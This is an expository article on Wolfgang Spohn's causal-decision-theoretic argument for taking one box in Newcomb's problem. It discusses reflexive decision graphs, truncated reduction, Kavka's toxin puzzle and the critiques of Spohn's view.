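# Wolfgang Spohn's causal argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem

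## Newcomb's problem and the causal theory Spohn started from

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969, and it has divided philosophers ever since, because two ways of judging an act that nearly always agree give different answers in this case. The usual answer among specialists is to take both boxes, since nothing you do now can change what is in them. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, defended that answer from 1976 and later gave it up. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, keeps most of the theory behind two-boxing but argues that it favours taking one box once it takes account of how acts come about.

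### The problem and the two answers

You stand before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already guessed which you will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. You know all this, and that her past predictions have been remarkably accurate.

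| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose she is right 99 times in 100 (an illustrative figure; Spohn gives none). Then people who take one box find the million 99 percent of the time and average $990,000, while people who take both find it 1 percent of the time and average $11,000. On these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average whenever her accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

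The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on the predictor's record. It compares the two options within each column of the table. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. Spohn points out that the argument depends on your act having no causal influence on the prediction, not on the order of events. Putting the prediction in the past is a vivid way to rule out that influence.

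Each argument goes with a general theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, ranks acts by the outcomes you should expect given that you perform them. One-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT in its standard form favours one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about, and your act does not bring about the million. Versions of CDT differ over which probabilities express "what an act brings about". Allan Gibbard and William Harper used probabilities of conditionals ("if I took one box, I would get ..."), and Brian Skyrms added explicit hypotheses about causes. Spohn always preferred to use only ordinary probabilities of ordinary propositions.

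Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 percent of the 1,071 respondents who took a position on the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 percent towards one, and 31 percent gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). Another 714 skipped the question or did not know it well enough. Decision theorists, the audience Spohn has to persuade, are much less evenly split. Of the 48 in the sample, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent one.

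### Drawing the problem as a causal graph

Spohn works with causal graphs, in which each node stands for a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly influences the second. His graph for Newcomb's problem has three nodes: B for what you do with the boxes, P for the prediction, and M for the money you end up with. One arrow runs from B to M and another from P to M, but there is none between B and P. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so M's parents are B and P, and B and P have none.

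The arrows constrain the probabilities through a standard assumption called the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once you know the values of a variable's parents, you can learn more about it only from variables downstream of it. B and P have no parents, and neither is downstream of the other, so the graph makes them unconditionally independent. Learning what you did would therefore give you no information about the prediction.

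That looks wrong, because anyone who had watched the predictor at work would find acts and predictions closely correlated, and you believe in the correlation yourself. Spohn says the two-boxer's picture leaves out the predictor's success. Causal decision theorists accept the correlation but deny that you should use it when deciding what to do. Spohn's own reason why a rational agent may set aside a correlation she believes in goes back to the 1970s.

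### No probabilities for one's own acts

In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) gave two arguments that an adequate decision model must contain no subjective probabilities for the agent's acts, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. He defined an act as anything that the model treats as fully under the agent's control.

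One reason is that you don't need probabilities for your own acts to make a decision. You need to know how much you would like the results of each act and how likely each result is if you do the act. Then you pick the act you like best, however likely you were to pick it. Spohn also held that a decision model should contain only what choices and preferences can reveal, and yours would not reveal the probability of the act.

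The other argument is about betting. The odds at which you will bet on rain normally show your probability for rain. Suppose instead that someone offers you a bet on your own act, when you mildly prefer to do something else. Whatever the odds, you will take the bet, do the act and collect if the winnings are large enough to make up for the preference, and decline if they are not.

People do say things like "I'm unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn takes such a remark to be about the situations the speaker expects to face. It will probably be too cold for shorts, and probably nobody will offer the speaker money to wear them. The remark is out of place once the speaker has to choose.

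Spohn also concluded that, if the ban on act probabilities holds, an agent may not assign an unconditional probability to an event she thinks more likely given one act than given another, because simple algebra would then yield a probability for the act. To apply this to Newcomb's problem, as Spohn did not, suppose an agent gives the million a probability of 0.5 overall, 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. Her probability of one-boxing must then be (0.5 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), which is 0.5. Under the ban, she may keep the overall figure only by treating the million as independent of what she does.

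Isaac Levi, who held much the same view, summed it up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." In 2002 Rabinowicz criticized the arguments for it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* He first made the betting argument precise. Suppose a bet on act A is worth taking only if it nets you more than 4. You take a bet that costs 10 and pays 15, because it nets 5. You refuse a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, because it nets only 2, although the ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both. No single ratio marks where you stop betting, so nothing in your betting could count as your probability for A.

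Rabinowicz objected that this reasoning works only if you are certain that you will do A once you have bet on it, and a defender of the slogan cannot allow such certainty about your own choice. He then repaired the argument. Merely offering a bet on A makes A more likely, so bets cannot measure how likely A was beforehand. He accepted this and concluded that the fault lies with betting as a measure of belief, since a belief may exist even if no ordinary bet could reveal it.

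He was also unconvinced by the claim that act probabilities are useless, since they could be useless and still do no harm. If you had good evidence yesterday that you would choose A today, and you still have that evidence, he saw no reason why the belief should vanish when you begin to deliberate. The belief might even be useful, for instance in helping you see which options are not worth much thought.

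Levi continued to defend the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, while Hájek tried to rebut many of the main arguments for it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replied that Hájek had missed the most plausible version of the thesis. *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), which comes from the causal camp, also objects that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

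Rabinowicz seems to be right about betting. The argument from uselessness holds up better, at least in the modest form Spohn gives it in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, an undated later talk. He grants there that you can easily predict your present act once you have worked out which one is best. But the prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it, so a model of the decision can leave it out. This argument is about keeping the model simple, and it does not require anyone to lose a belief when they start to deliberate.

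### Cutting the arrows into the act

Spohn derives a second principle from the ban on act probabilities, that an action node has no parents. A variable with parents needs probabilities that depend on the values of those parents, and the model has no such probabilities for acts, so no arrow can lead into an act. Acts still have causes, which an observer can trace and which Spohn thinks it would be silly to deny. They are missing only from the model you use to deliberate.

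Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop the theory of causal graphs, reached the same place from the other side, by asking what happens when an observer becomes an agent. The observer has a complete graph in which acts have causes like everything else. To get the probability of a whole course of events, the observer takes each variable, looks up the probability of its value given the values of its parents, and multiplies all these numbers together. When the observer gains the power to set the act at will, the old causes of the act no longer matter. So one deletes every arrow into the action node, a step known as truncation, and strikes the corresponding factor from the product. For a course of action h and a way w for all the other variables to turn out, the result is the truncated factorisation that Spohn adopts:

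p_h(w) = ∏ p(a | parents of a), where a runs over the values of the non-action variables only.

In words, the act takes the value h, and everything else still depends on its own causes. The agent then picks the h with the highest expected utility, calculated with p_h. These probabilities can differ from ordinary probabilities conditional on the act, because ordinary conditioning also treats the act as evidence about its causes.

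An example that is not in Spohn's paper shows the difference. Half of all players are disposed to take one box and half to take both, the predictor reads the disposition without error, and players follow their disposition 99 times in 100. In the observer's graph, one arrow runs from the disposition to the prediction and another from the disposition to the act. Of the players who take one box, 99 percent find the million, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Truncating the graph removes the arrow from disposition to act, and with it the factor for the act. Each disposition still has probability 0.5, and the prediction still matches it. The million is therefore there with probability 0.5 whichever act you set, and the expected payoffs become $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two.

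Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever the probability that the million is there, not only when it is 0.5. Let q be that probability, which is the same whatever you do. One box is worth 1,000,000q dollars and two boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. This is why the dispute over act probabilities has little effect on the verdict. An agent who predicts her own act may change her estimate of q as she leans one way or the other, but two boxes are still worth $1,000 more as long as she compares both acts at the same q. A defender of two boxes can therefore concede everything to Rabinowicz and rest the case on truncation alone.

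### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Still, one-boxers end up richer. David Lewis, a causal decision theorist, used their taunt to two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", as the title of a 1981 paper. According to Spohn, the usual answer is that a rational person can do nothing about it if irrationality is rewarded. On this view, the predictor pays people for being disposed to choose badly, and there is no million to win by the time a two-boxer chooses.

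Spohn was content with this for more than two decades. He had worked out his version of CDT in 1976, and he defended two-boxing in his German book of 1978. By 2003 he had changed his mind. In a note to *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003), he describes himself as a long-time "fervent defender of the two-box solution" who no longer holds that view. He had conceived that paper, which is mainly about the prisoner's dilemma, during a research stay in Bielefeld in the summer of 2000. He presented a first version of the later paper in April 2003, at a conference in Irvine for the philosopher Karel Lambert's 75th birthday. The journal *Synthese* printed the final version in 2012, though the article's digital identifier suggests that it appeared online in 2011.

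By then the old answer sounded "self-pitying" and "just wrong" to Spohn. He wrote that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". On their own, these remarks express a change of attitude more than an argument. If the three-node graph is correct, so is the two-boxer's answer, even if it sounds self-pitying, because nobody facing a box that is already full or empty gains by leaving $1,000 behind.

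Spohn does not dispute that conditional. He keeps both principles, which he regards as one way of stating CDT, and he dismisses backwards causation as absurd. He objects to the graph because it has a node for taking the boxes but none for the decision to take them, the state of mind that causes the act.

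## The toxin puzzle: one decision behind both the reward and the act

Spohn thinks the missing decision is easier to see in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Kavka's version, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka’s toxin puzzle*, an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would reach your bank account hours before you were due to drink.

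In Spohn's version of the story, a scientist offers you $10,000 if you intend to drink, at noon, a toxin that would make you sick for a few hours. The scientist checks your intention with a "cerebroscope", a device that reads it from your brain.

Most people would put up with a few hours of sickness for $10,000. But by noon the device has already given its reading, and drinking can only make you ill. You can work this out before midnight, and if you already know that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. The device would detect a pretended intention.

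### Deciding late and deciding early

In a causal graph of the acts and events in this story, drinking influences how you feel in the afternoon, and the reading influences whether you get the reward. No arrow connects one pair with the other, so refusing dominates drinking, just as taking both boxes dominates taking one.

Spohn then adds a decision node, which stands for the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention and causes the act. Its place in the graph depends on when you decide.

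In the late-decision graph, you make up your mind in front of the glass. The decision comes after the reading and affects only whether you drink, so you should refuse. In the early-decision graph, you make up your mind before midnight, and arrows run from that decision to both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink therefore causes both the reward and the sickness. The reward outweighs the sickness, so you decide to drink, and at noon you empty the glass without further thought. Spohn prefers this graph because the scientist asked for a decision before midnight, and someone who fits the late-decision graph hasn't made one by then.

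Spohn gives no figures, so suppose that the sickness is as bad as losing $500, that the device is right 95 percent of the time whichever way you have decided, and that you always do what you decided to do. Deciding early to drink is then worth 0.95 × 10,000 − 500, or $9,000. Deciding to refuse is worth 0.05 × 10,000, or $500, because you collect only when the device is wrong.

On these figures, drinking would still come out ahead with a much less accurate device, as long as it was right more than 52.5 percent of the time. Wapner (2024) considers the puzzle with a fallible lie detector and cites estimates that current ones are 70 to 80 percent accurate. At 70 percent, drinking would be worth $6,500 and refusing $3,000.

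These sums change if the reading is independent of the act, as it is when you decide late. Refusing the toxin is then $500 better whatever the probability of a positive reading, just as taking two boxes is $1,000 better at any fixed probability of the million.

### Building the decision into the model

Spohn uses the term "reflexive decision graph" for a causal graph that includes decisions as well as acts. Each action node has exactly one parent, a decision node, and each decision node has at least one action node among its effects. Anything else that influences an act, such as your upbringing, does so through the decision.

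The definition otherwise allows one decision to settle several acts and to come long before them, as when people choose a holiday months ahead. It also allows a decision to have effects besides the acts it causes. Spohn says his entire argument "stands and falls" with this last possibility, and he doesn't think it needs a cerebroscope, since people read one another's intentions from faces, gestures and emotions.

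To turn the graph into a model of a choice, Spohn adds utilities and a probability measure over all the variables, including the agent's own decisions and acts. He says the model must meet four more conditions, but only two, SK and TR, matter for the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem. The other two, which he only sketches, concern the general rule for choosing and the agent's beliefs and desires at later decisions.

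Spohn takes the self-knowledge condition, SK, from Ellery Eells's 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. It requires that, at the time of the first decision node, the agent knows what decision situation she is in. If Δ₀ is that node, one of its values, δ₀, has probability 1.

This leads to a circle. δ₀ represents the agent's present decision situation, but so does the whole model, of which δ₀ is only a part. Spohn replies that two models can represent the same situation when one is a reduction of the other. Condition TR therefore requires δ₀ to be the truncated reduction of the full model, which one obtains as follows:

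1. Remove the first decision node, along with every arrow into or out of it.
2. Draw an arrow from each cause of the decision to each of its effects other than the acts it settles.
3. Draw an arrow from each act that the decision settles to each of the decision's other effects, even if the effect comes earlier than the act.
4. Leave those acts without parents.
5. Keep the utilities and the remaining probabilities, but drop the agent's certainty that she is in δ₀ and everything that follows from it, including the probabilities of those acts.

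The ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts therefore applies again to the acts now at issue. In the toxin puzzle, nothing in the graph causes the decision, so step 3 adds the only new arrow, from drinking at noon back to the reading at midnight.

Step 5 matters too, because if the agent stays certain of what she has decided, refusing is worth more than drinking either way. With the figures above, if she is certain that she has decided to drink, her chance of the reward is 95 percent whatever she does, so drinking is worth $9,000 and refusing $9,500. If she is certain that she has decided to refuse, drinking is worth nothing and refusing $500.

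Spohn says that the extra beliefs in the reflexive model do not affect which act is best. In this example they would if the agent used them, so he needs the stronger claim that she may not use them. That seems reasonable while she is deliberating, because she cannot take as given the decision she is trying to make.

### Why the backward arrow is not backward causation

An arrow from noon to the midnight before looks like backward causation, which Spohn rules out as absurd. His answer depends on what arrows mean after a variable is removed from a graph.

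In an example that is not from Spohn's paper, falling air pressure lowers a barometer and later brings a storm. If you remove air pressure from the graph, the barometer and the storm are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Spohn's ordinary rule for reduction draws it from the earlier variable to the later one, here from the barometer to the storm. This doesn't mean that barometers cause storms, because an arrow in a reduced graph expresses direct influence only relative to the variables that remain. Putting the missing variable back may show that the arrow stands for a chain of causes or for a common cause.

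The arrow from drinking to the reading must stand for a common cause, the early decision, because every arrow in the full graph runs forward in time and so no chain of causes can lead from drinking to the earlier reading. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow".

The procedure does not turn every correlation with an act into a reason for or against it. Suppose a reckless temperament makes people more likely both to decide to drink and to crash their cars. Truncation leaves no arrow from temperament to drinking, so the agent doesn't count a higher risk of crashing against drinking. The model keeps only correlations that come from the decision's own effects, which is why Spohn says he has not adopted evidential decision theory.

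### What the order of steps decides

Step 3 departs from the ordinary rule. Under that rule, the arrow would run from the reading, which comes first, to the drinking. Truncation deletes all arrows into the act, so it would delete this one, and the agent would then have to refuse to drink.

Reversing the order of the steps doesn't help either. If you truncate the full graph first, you delete the arrow from the decision to the drinking. The reading is then the decision's only remaining effect, and removing the decision adds no arrow at all. Spohn doesn't set the three procedures side by side, but with the figures above they compare like this:

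| Procedure | Link between drinking and reading at the end | Better act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reduction, then truncation | None | Refusing, by $500 |
| Truncation, then reduction | None | Refusing, by $500 |
| Spohn's modified reduction, then truncation | Arrow from drinking to reading | Drinking, by $8,500 |

The probabilities show how the direction of one arrow can matter so much. Suppose an observer thinks you are equally likely to decide either way. For her, the probability that you drink and the reading is positive is 0.475. She can write this as the probability of drinking times the probability of a positive reading given drinking, or as the probability of a positive reading times the probability of drinking given that reading. Both products are 0.5 × 0.95.

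Both products represent the same beliefs, but they give different results once truncation removes the factor for the act. Truncating the first product leaves a 0.95 chance of a positive reading if you drink. Truncating the second leaves a 0.5 chance whether or not you drink, so drinking is worth $4,500 and refusing is worth $5,000.

Spohn calls the modification the "final crucial step" of his explanation and defends it with an argument about timing. The decision causes both the reading and the drinking, whichever happens first. Under the ordinary rule, however, their order would change what you should do. Suppose the device scans your brain before midnight but takes until six the next evening to produce its reading. The reading now comes after the drinking, so the arrow runs from the drinking to the reading and survives truncation, and you should drink. With a faster device, whose reading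 comes before the drinking, you should refuse. But what you ought to do at noon surely doesn't depend on the device's speed.

This is a good argument against the ordinary rule, but it doesn't establish Spohn's rule. Truncating first also treats early and late readings alike, since it disconnects both from the act. Spohn excludes that option by asking for a graph that retains the information about the common cause. A traditional causal decision theorist would reply that an agent should discard this information by truncating.

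A more direct defence treats the decision as the thing you set freely, and needs no backward arrow. Setting it to "drink" makes a positive reading 95 percent likely through an ordinary forward arrow, so it is worth $9,000, while setting it to "refuse" is worth $500. The modified reduction gives the same figures as long as you always do what you decided, because it counts the decision's effects as effects of the act. The verdict then comes from evaluating the decision instead of the act at noon. This calculation is causal, but it assumes that you choose once, before midnight.

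### Can you reopen the decision at noon?

An agent who decided early to drink can still gain $500 at noon by walking away. If she can reconsider, she seems to have every reason to walk away. If she foresees this at midnight, it is unclear whether she can decide to drink at all.

Spohn replies that, on his understanding of deciding, this agent has not decided. Someone who has decided intends to keep to the decision until it is time to act, refuses to reconsider, and does not even think that she might reconsider. Spohn allows that people do decide twice. A woman may firmly promise to marry a man and two weeks later just as firmly not want to, and an observer need not deny that she meant her promise. But a reflexive graph represents the agent's own view, and an agent who expects to make a second decision about the same act admits that the first was not a real one.

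That settles what "decided" means in the model, but it doesn't show that a rational person can be in that state when she knows she will have a reason to change her mind. Spohn's everyday examples help only a little. When people go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, the plan usually still looks worthwhile to them. In the toxin puzzle, the agent knows when she decides that drinking the toxin won't look worthwhile at noon.

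In an online discussion in 2023, one reader of Spohn's paper granted that early deciders should drink the toxin and take one box, but denied that anyone can decide early. At noon you still have to choose whether to follow through, he argued, so your earlier commitment is more like advice from a close friend, which you are free to ignore. People who resolve to do the dishes tomorrow often don't. In the toxin puzzle, he added, people would abandon the plan out of instrumental rationality rather than weakness of will, if causal decision theory is right about what instrumental rationality is.

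Another participant answered with a few lines of code. The program checks whether it has already stored a decision for the case at hand, returns that decision if it has, and deliberates only if it hasn't. The objector said he was talking about humans. The participant replied that humans do keep commitments, and that their occasional failures don't show commitment is impossible, just as their occasional irrationality doesn't show rationality is impossible. A third participant described setting out to cover 100 miles and pausing on the way so that the determination to finish could overcome fatigue. The objector thought the real decision had come at the pause.

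The program does show that an agent can fit the early-decision graph without being incoherent. Whether a particular person can bind herself this way is a question about her psychology, and broken resolutions don't show that nobody can. The objector's point about instrumental rationality is harder to answer. He assumes that rationality requires a fresh calculation at noon, whereas Spohn assumes that a rational agent can finish calculating before midnight. Neither gives an argument the other would have to accept.

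### The missing rule for several decisions

A complete reflexive theory would also need a rule for agents who face several decisions and may have different beliefs and desires at each. Spohn wrote in 2012 that he did not know the rule and thought nobody did. He expected it to work backwards. The agent would first find the best act for every situation that could arise at the last decision node, then take those answers as given at the decision before it, and so on back to the present.

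Spohn's procedure resembles what economists call sophisticated choice, in which you predict what you will want later and pick the best plan you will actually carry out. But a single decision may settle a long series of acts, so the procedure also has elements of resolute choice, a rule associated with Edward McClennen, in which you adopt a plan and stick to it.

Spohn argues that the toxin puzzle doesn't need the general rule, because its model has one decision node and one action node. Removing the decision node leaves an ordinary choice about a single act, for which maximising expected utility is enough. He is right about the graph as he draws it, but someone who wonders whether to decide tonight or wait until noon is considering two possible decision nodes.

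Working backwards favours committing tonight, but it doesn't show whether she can. Committing is worth $9,000. If she leaves the matter open, she will refuse at noon, which is worth $500 if the device treats indecision the same way as a refusal.

Spohn has since pursued the general rule in two funded projects. The first ran from 2011 to 2016 and dealt with planning for arbitrary changes in one's beliefs and desires, according to *Reflexive Rationality* by the DFG, the German research funder that paid for it. In his *Application for a Koselleck Projekt* for the second, Spohn promised a systematic treatment of precommitment, which he explained as "letting the others see that one is determined early on". The summary on the University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory* page treats when to decide as itself a decision, and uses the name "commissive rationality" for an account of when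 to commit early and when to wait.

Two of the project's associates, Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels, have published on another part of this programme, the geometry of dependency equilibria. Dependency equilibrium is Spohn's solution concept for games in which the players' acts may be correlated. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) provides software for computing the geometric objects they introduced.

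*Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) proposes a decision rule for agents who expect their beliefs or desires to change. Spohn had complained in the application that existing rules divide a person into stages that each pursue their own interest. Under the new rule, the agent instead judges how favourable each change would be and plans accordingly. Learning usually improves one's point of view, and forgetting makes it worse. Spohn's other examples, from his talk on free will, are a growing taste for good wine, which you may fight or cultivate, and the preferences you expect to have in old age, which you may welcome or hate.

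The paper's abstract doesn't mention when to commit, and the project doesn't seem to have published an answer. It isn't clear that the new rule provides one for the toxin puzzle. Between midnight and noon the agent forgets nothing, acquires no new tastes, and learns only that midnight has passed. If learning usually improves a point of view, her judgement at noon should count at least as much as her judgement the night before.

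## Newcomb's problem: was the decision made before the prediction?

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for a decision before midnight, so the story puts the decision before the brain reading. Newcomb's story contains no such request. You may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, and you seem to make up your mind in front of them. To get the same result, Spohn has to argue that your decision already existed when the predictor examined you and that it influenced her prediction.

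### Two explanations of the predictor's success

Your act and the prediction are correlated, although neither causes the other. A principle that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach implies that they must have a common cause. Ellery Eells, from whom Spohn took the self-knowledge condition, accepted this in 1982 but left the common cause unspecified. In Spohn's graph of Eells's view, it is labelled X and has one arrow to the prediction and another to the decision. X might be a character trait or something in your upbringing. No arrow runs directly from X to the act, because Eells and Spohn both treat the decision as the complete cause of the act.

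It follows that X can be correlated with your act only through your decision. Once you know your decision situation, you learn nothing more about X from your act, and so nothing more about the prediction. Your self-knowledge screens off the correlation, so you should take both boxes. Eells reached this answer as an evidential decision theorist, although standard EDT favours one box.

Spohn removes X and draws an arrow from the decision to the prediction, so that the decision is the common cause of the prediction and the act. He calls this suggestion "shamefully simple", and it changes the answer from two boxes to one. If the predictor is again right 99 times in 100, and you always do what you decide, then deciding on one box gives you a 99 percent chance of the million and is worth $990,000. Deciding on both gives you a 1 percent chance of the million plus a certain $1,000, and is worth $11,000.

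These are the evidential theorist's figures from the start of the discussion, but here they measure the effects of a decision. One-boxing would still be better if the influence were much weaker. Taking one box costs you $1,000, a thousandth of the million, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever deciding on it raises the chance of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone who accepted Spohn's arrow would think the influence too weak to matter, so the remaining question is whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

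We cannot tell from the predictor's record whether the decision was made before the prediction, because Eells's graph fits a 99 percent success rate as well as Spohn's does. If something unrelated to X changed your decision before the examination, the prediction would also change on Spohn's graph but not on Eells's.

### Does self-knowledge undo Spohn's result as well?

Eells's argument seems to apply to Spohn's graph too, where the decision also lies between the act and the prediction. An agent who knows her decision should again find that her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and so take both boxes. Spohn's condition SK even requires her to be certain of her decision situation.

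Spohn avoids the result, as in the toxin puzzle, by truncated reduction, which removes that certainty before the agent compares her acts. In his graph, truncation leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction. In Eells's graph, the decision's only effect is the act, so there is no such arrow, and truncation cuts the act off from X. The table gives the expected payoffs, which Spohn does not calculate. The figures for Eells's graph rest on the assumption that X makes the two predictions equally likely overall.

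| What the agent works with | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Either graph, certain that she decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Either graph, certain that she decided on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Eells's graph after truncated reduction | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Spohn's graph after truncated reduction | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in every row but the last. Spohn therefore needs both the arrow from decision to prediction and the rule that an agent may not reason from the decision she has made. The rule is reasonable for someone still deciding, but harder to defend for someone who finds, on reflection, that she decided long ago, which is how Spohn will describe the person in front of the boxes.

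### Is a choice an intervention?

Both graphs omit the arrows into the act, which raises the question of what justifies an agent in removing them. In work on causal models, removing the arrows into a variable is correct for an intervention, which sets the variable by means independent of its usual causes. A researcher who tosses a coin to decide who gets a drug intervenes in this sense. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* describes intervening on one's own act, very roughly, as making oneself act by means that no other factor in the model causes.

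Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that causal and evidential decision theorists can share one rule for choosing, and that their dispute is about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Causal theorists think that one does, which evidential theorists deny. Stern (2019) examines this account in *Decision and Intervention* and tries to generalise it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that real choices are interventions. His *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which your disposition fully determines your act, and the predictor errs only because she sees the disposition imperfectly. No intervention is possible, because nothing independent of the disposition could make you act. Yet you still face a choice, in the same sense as a robot running a fixed program. Conversely, if random electrical fluctuations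 in your muscles sometimes moved your hand to a box, they would count as interventions, but you would not be choosing anything.

Schwarz at first thought that causal theorists could do without the notion. They could treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two causal hypotheses and compare the acts under each, as David Lewis and Brian Skyrms do. Taking both boxes would then yield $1,000 more under either hypothesis. A conversation with Stern changed his mind about whether causal models allow this. In a standard model, every arrow must make some difference to the probabilities, but if the box is certainly full, the prediction can't affect the probability that it is full. So a single model that includes the predictor's known success rate has to cover both cases. Schwarz points out in *IDT again* that in this model the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever she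 decides, so her decision can hardly be an independent cause of her act. He concluded that decision theories built on causal models may recommend acting on mere correlations.

Schwarz does not discuss Spohn in either post, but his doubt affects both sides. It weakens the argument for two boxes that relies on truncating the causal graph, though Lewis's own argument for two boxes needs no graph. It doesn't favour Spohn, because he truncates the graph too. Moving the free choice back from the act to the decision raises the same doubt, because decisions also have causes. If full determination by earlier causes stops the act from being an intervention, it stops the decision from being one too.

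### Three stories about smoking

Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show when he lets a correlation count.

In the true story, smoking causes lung cancer, so you should not smoke. In the second story, smoking is harmless, but a gene tends to cause both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Decision theorists have long used this story against evidential decision theory (EDT). If you have the desire, you probably have the gene, and abstaining won't remove it. Spohn says you should smoke in this case, which he matches with Eells's graph.

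In the third story, Spohn's own variant, the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that does not involve smoking. The desire is now a common cause of the smoking and the disease, just as the decision in his graph is a common cause of the act and the prediction. In this case, Spohn says you should not smoke.

Spohn's view differs from EDT in distinguishing the second story from the third. In both, smokers get cancer more often although smoking does them no harm. Spohn ignores the correlation when it comes from a gene and counts it when it comes from the state of mind that produces the act.

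Spohn's verdict on the third story is less secure than he suggests. Someone who already has the desire has run the risk, and refusing a cigarette does nothing to reduce it. Spohn replies, in effect, that a rational person who knew about these side effects would not have the desire. That may be good advice for someone whose desires are still forming and respond to such knowledge. But it doesn't help a person who learns the facts at forty, after years of craving cigarettes, and the ordinary causal answer for her is to smoke if she likes. Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty if people learn the rules only after the predictor has examined them.

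### Is this still causal decision theory?

Spohn argues that a causal decision theorist can recommend one box, though this may seem contradictory to the many philosophers who associate CDT with two-boxing. He points out that Eells recommended two boxes and still counted as an evidential theorist, so the verdict cannot define the theory. Spohn instead classifies a theory by whether it holds that evidential relations matter in general. He denies that they do, as his advice to the person with the smoker's gene shows. He admits one exception, where the intention itself is the common cause, and in that case every arrow in the reflexive graph is an ordinary causal arrow.

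In October 2012, readers on the forum LessWrong argued over what the name "CDT" should cover, in a thread called *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*. One participant held that CDT takes a causal graph as its input and returns an act. On his view, people who give it a graph with no arrow from the choice to the prediction have made a mistake, and CDT takes one box when given the right graph. Another objected that generations of experts and students had used the name for a theory that "two boxes and defects against its clone", and that clever alternatives should have their own names. The first participant cited Spohn as a causal theorist who had come to accept taking one box. A third thought that the proposal was close to timeless decision theory. This participant granted that one could call that theory "CDT done properly", but thought that doing so would only cause confusion.

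Spohn agrees with the first participant about taking one box, but he rejects outright the idea that causation can run backwards in time, which the participant was willing to accept when a perfect predictor is involved. By his own test, Spohn's argument can fairly be called causal, because he judges decisions by their effects. But he evaluates the earlier decision instead of the act in front of the boxes. A two-boxer can therefore accept his whole calculation as an account of which decision it would have been good to make earlier.

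A case from the same thread shows how narrow Spohn's exception is. Suppose that the predictor recorded the position and momentum of every atom a million years ago and calculated your choice from that. The early state of the atoms causes both her prediction and your decision, through separate chains, and your decision influences nothing that she does. This common cause is as remote from your intention as the smoker's gene. Spohn does not discuss such a predictor, but on his criterion you should take both boxes, however accurate she is. His argument for one box covers only predictors who detect the decision itself. Timeless decision theory does not have this limit, because it adds a node for the computation that you and the predictor's model both carry out.

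### Committed before hearing of the problem

Spohn's argument requires that you had already decided when the predictor made her prediction. He concedes that the story as usually told seems to rule this out, but he considers that part of the story misleading. You begin to deliberate in front of the boxes because you learn the rules there, but that does not mean you decide there. He suggests that you were committed to one box all along and that deliberating only reveals this to you. You were decided early enough "simply by being rational", and the predictor presumably noticed your steady rationality. She could also tell a real commitment from an apparent one.

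Spohn grants that it sounds strange to be decided on a matter you have never thought about. He writes that this may be the weak part of his account, but that it is "the only weak part", and his treatment of the toxin puzzle doesn't share it. To make it seem less strange, he compares commitments with beliefs. Before anyone raised the question, you already believed that no polar bears live wild in Africa. Similarly, he says, people who reflect on what to do often find that they had already decided.

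The comparison works for questions with an easy answer, since anyone who knows a little about polar bears and Africa will give the same reply at once. But philosophers who have studied Newcomb's problem for years disagree about it, and Spohn himself defended taking two boxes for more than two decades. If a predictor had examined him in 1990, she would presumably have found him committed to two boxes, or at least firmly prepared to argue for them. It is hard to believe that he was committed to one box all that time without noticing.

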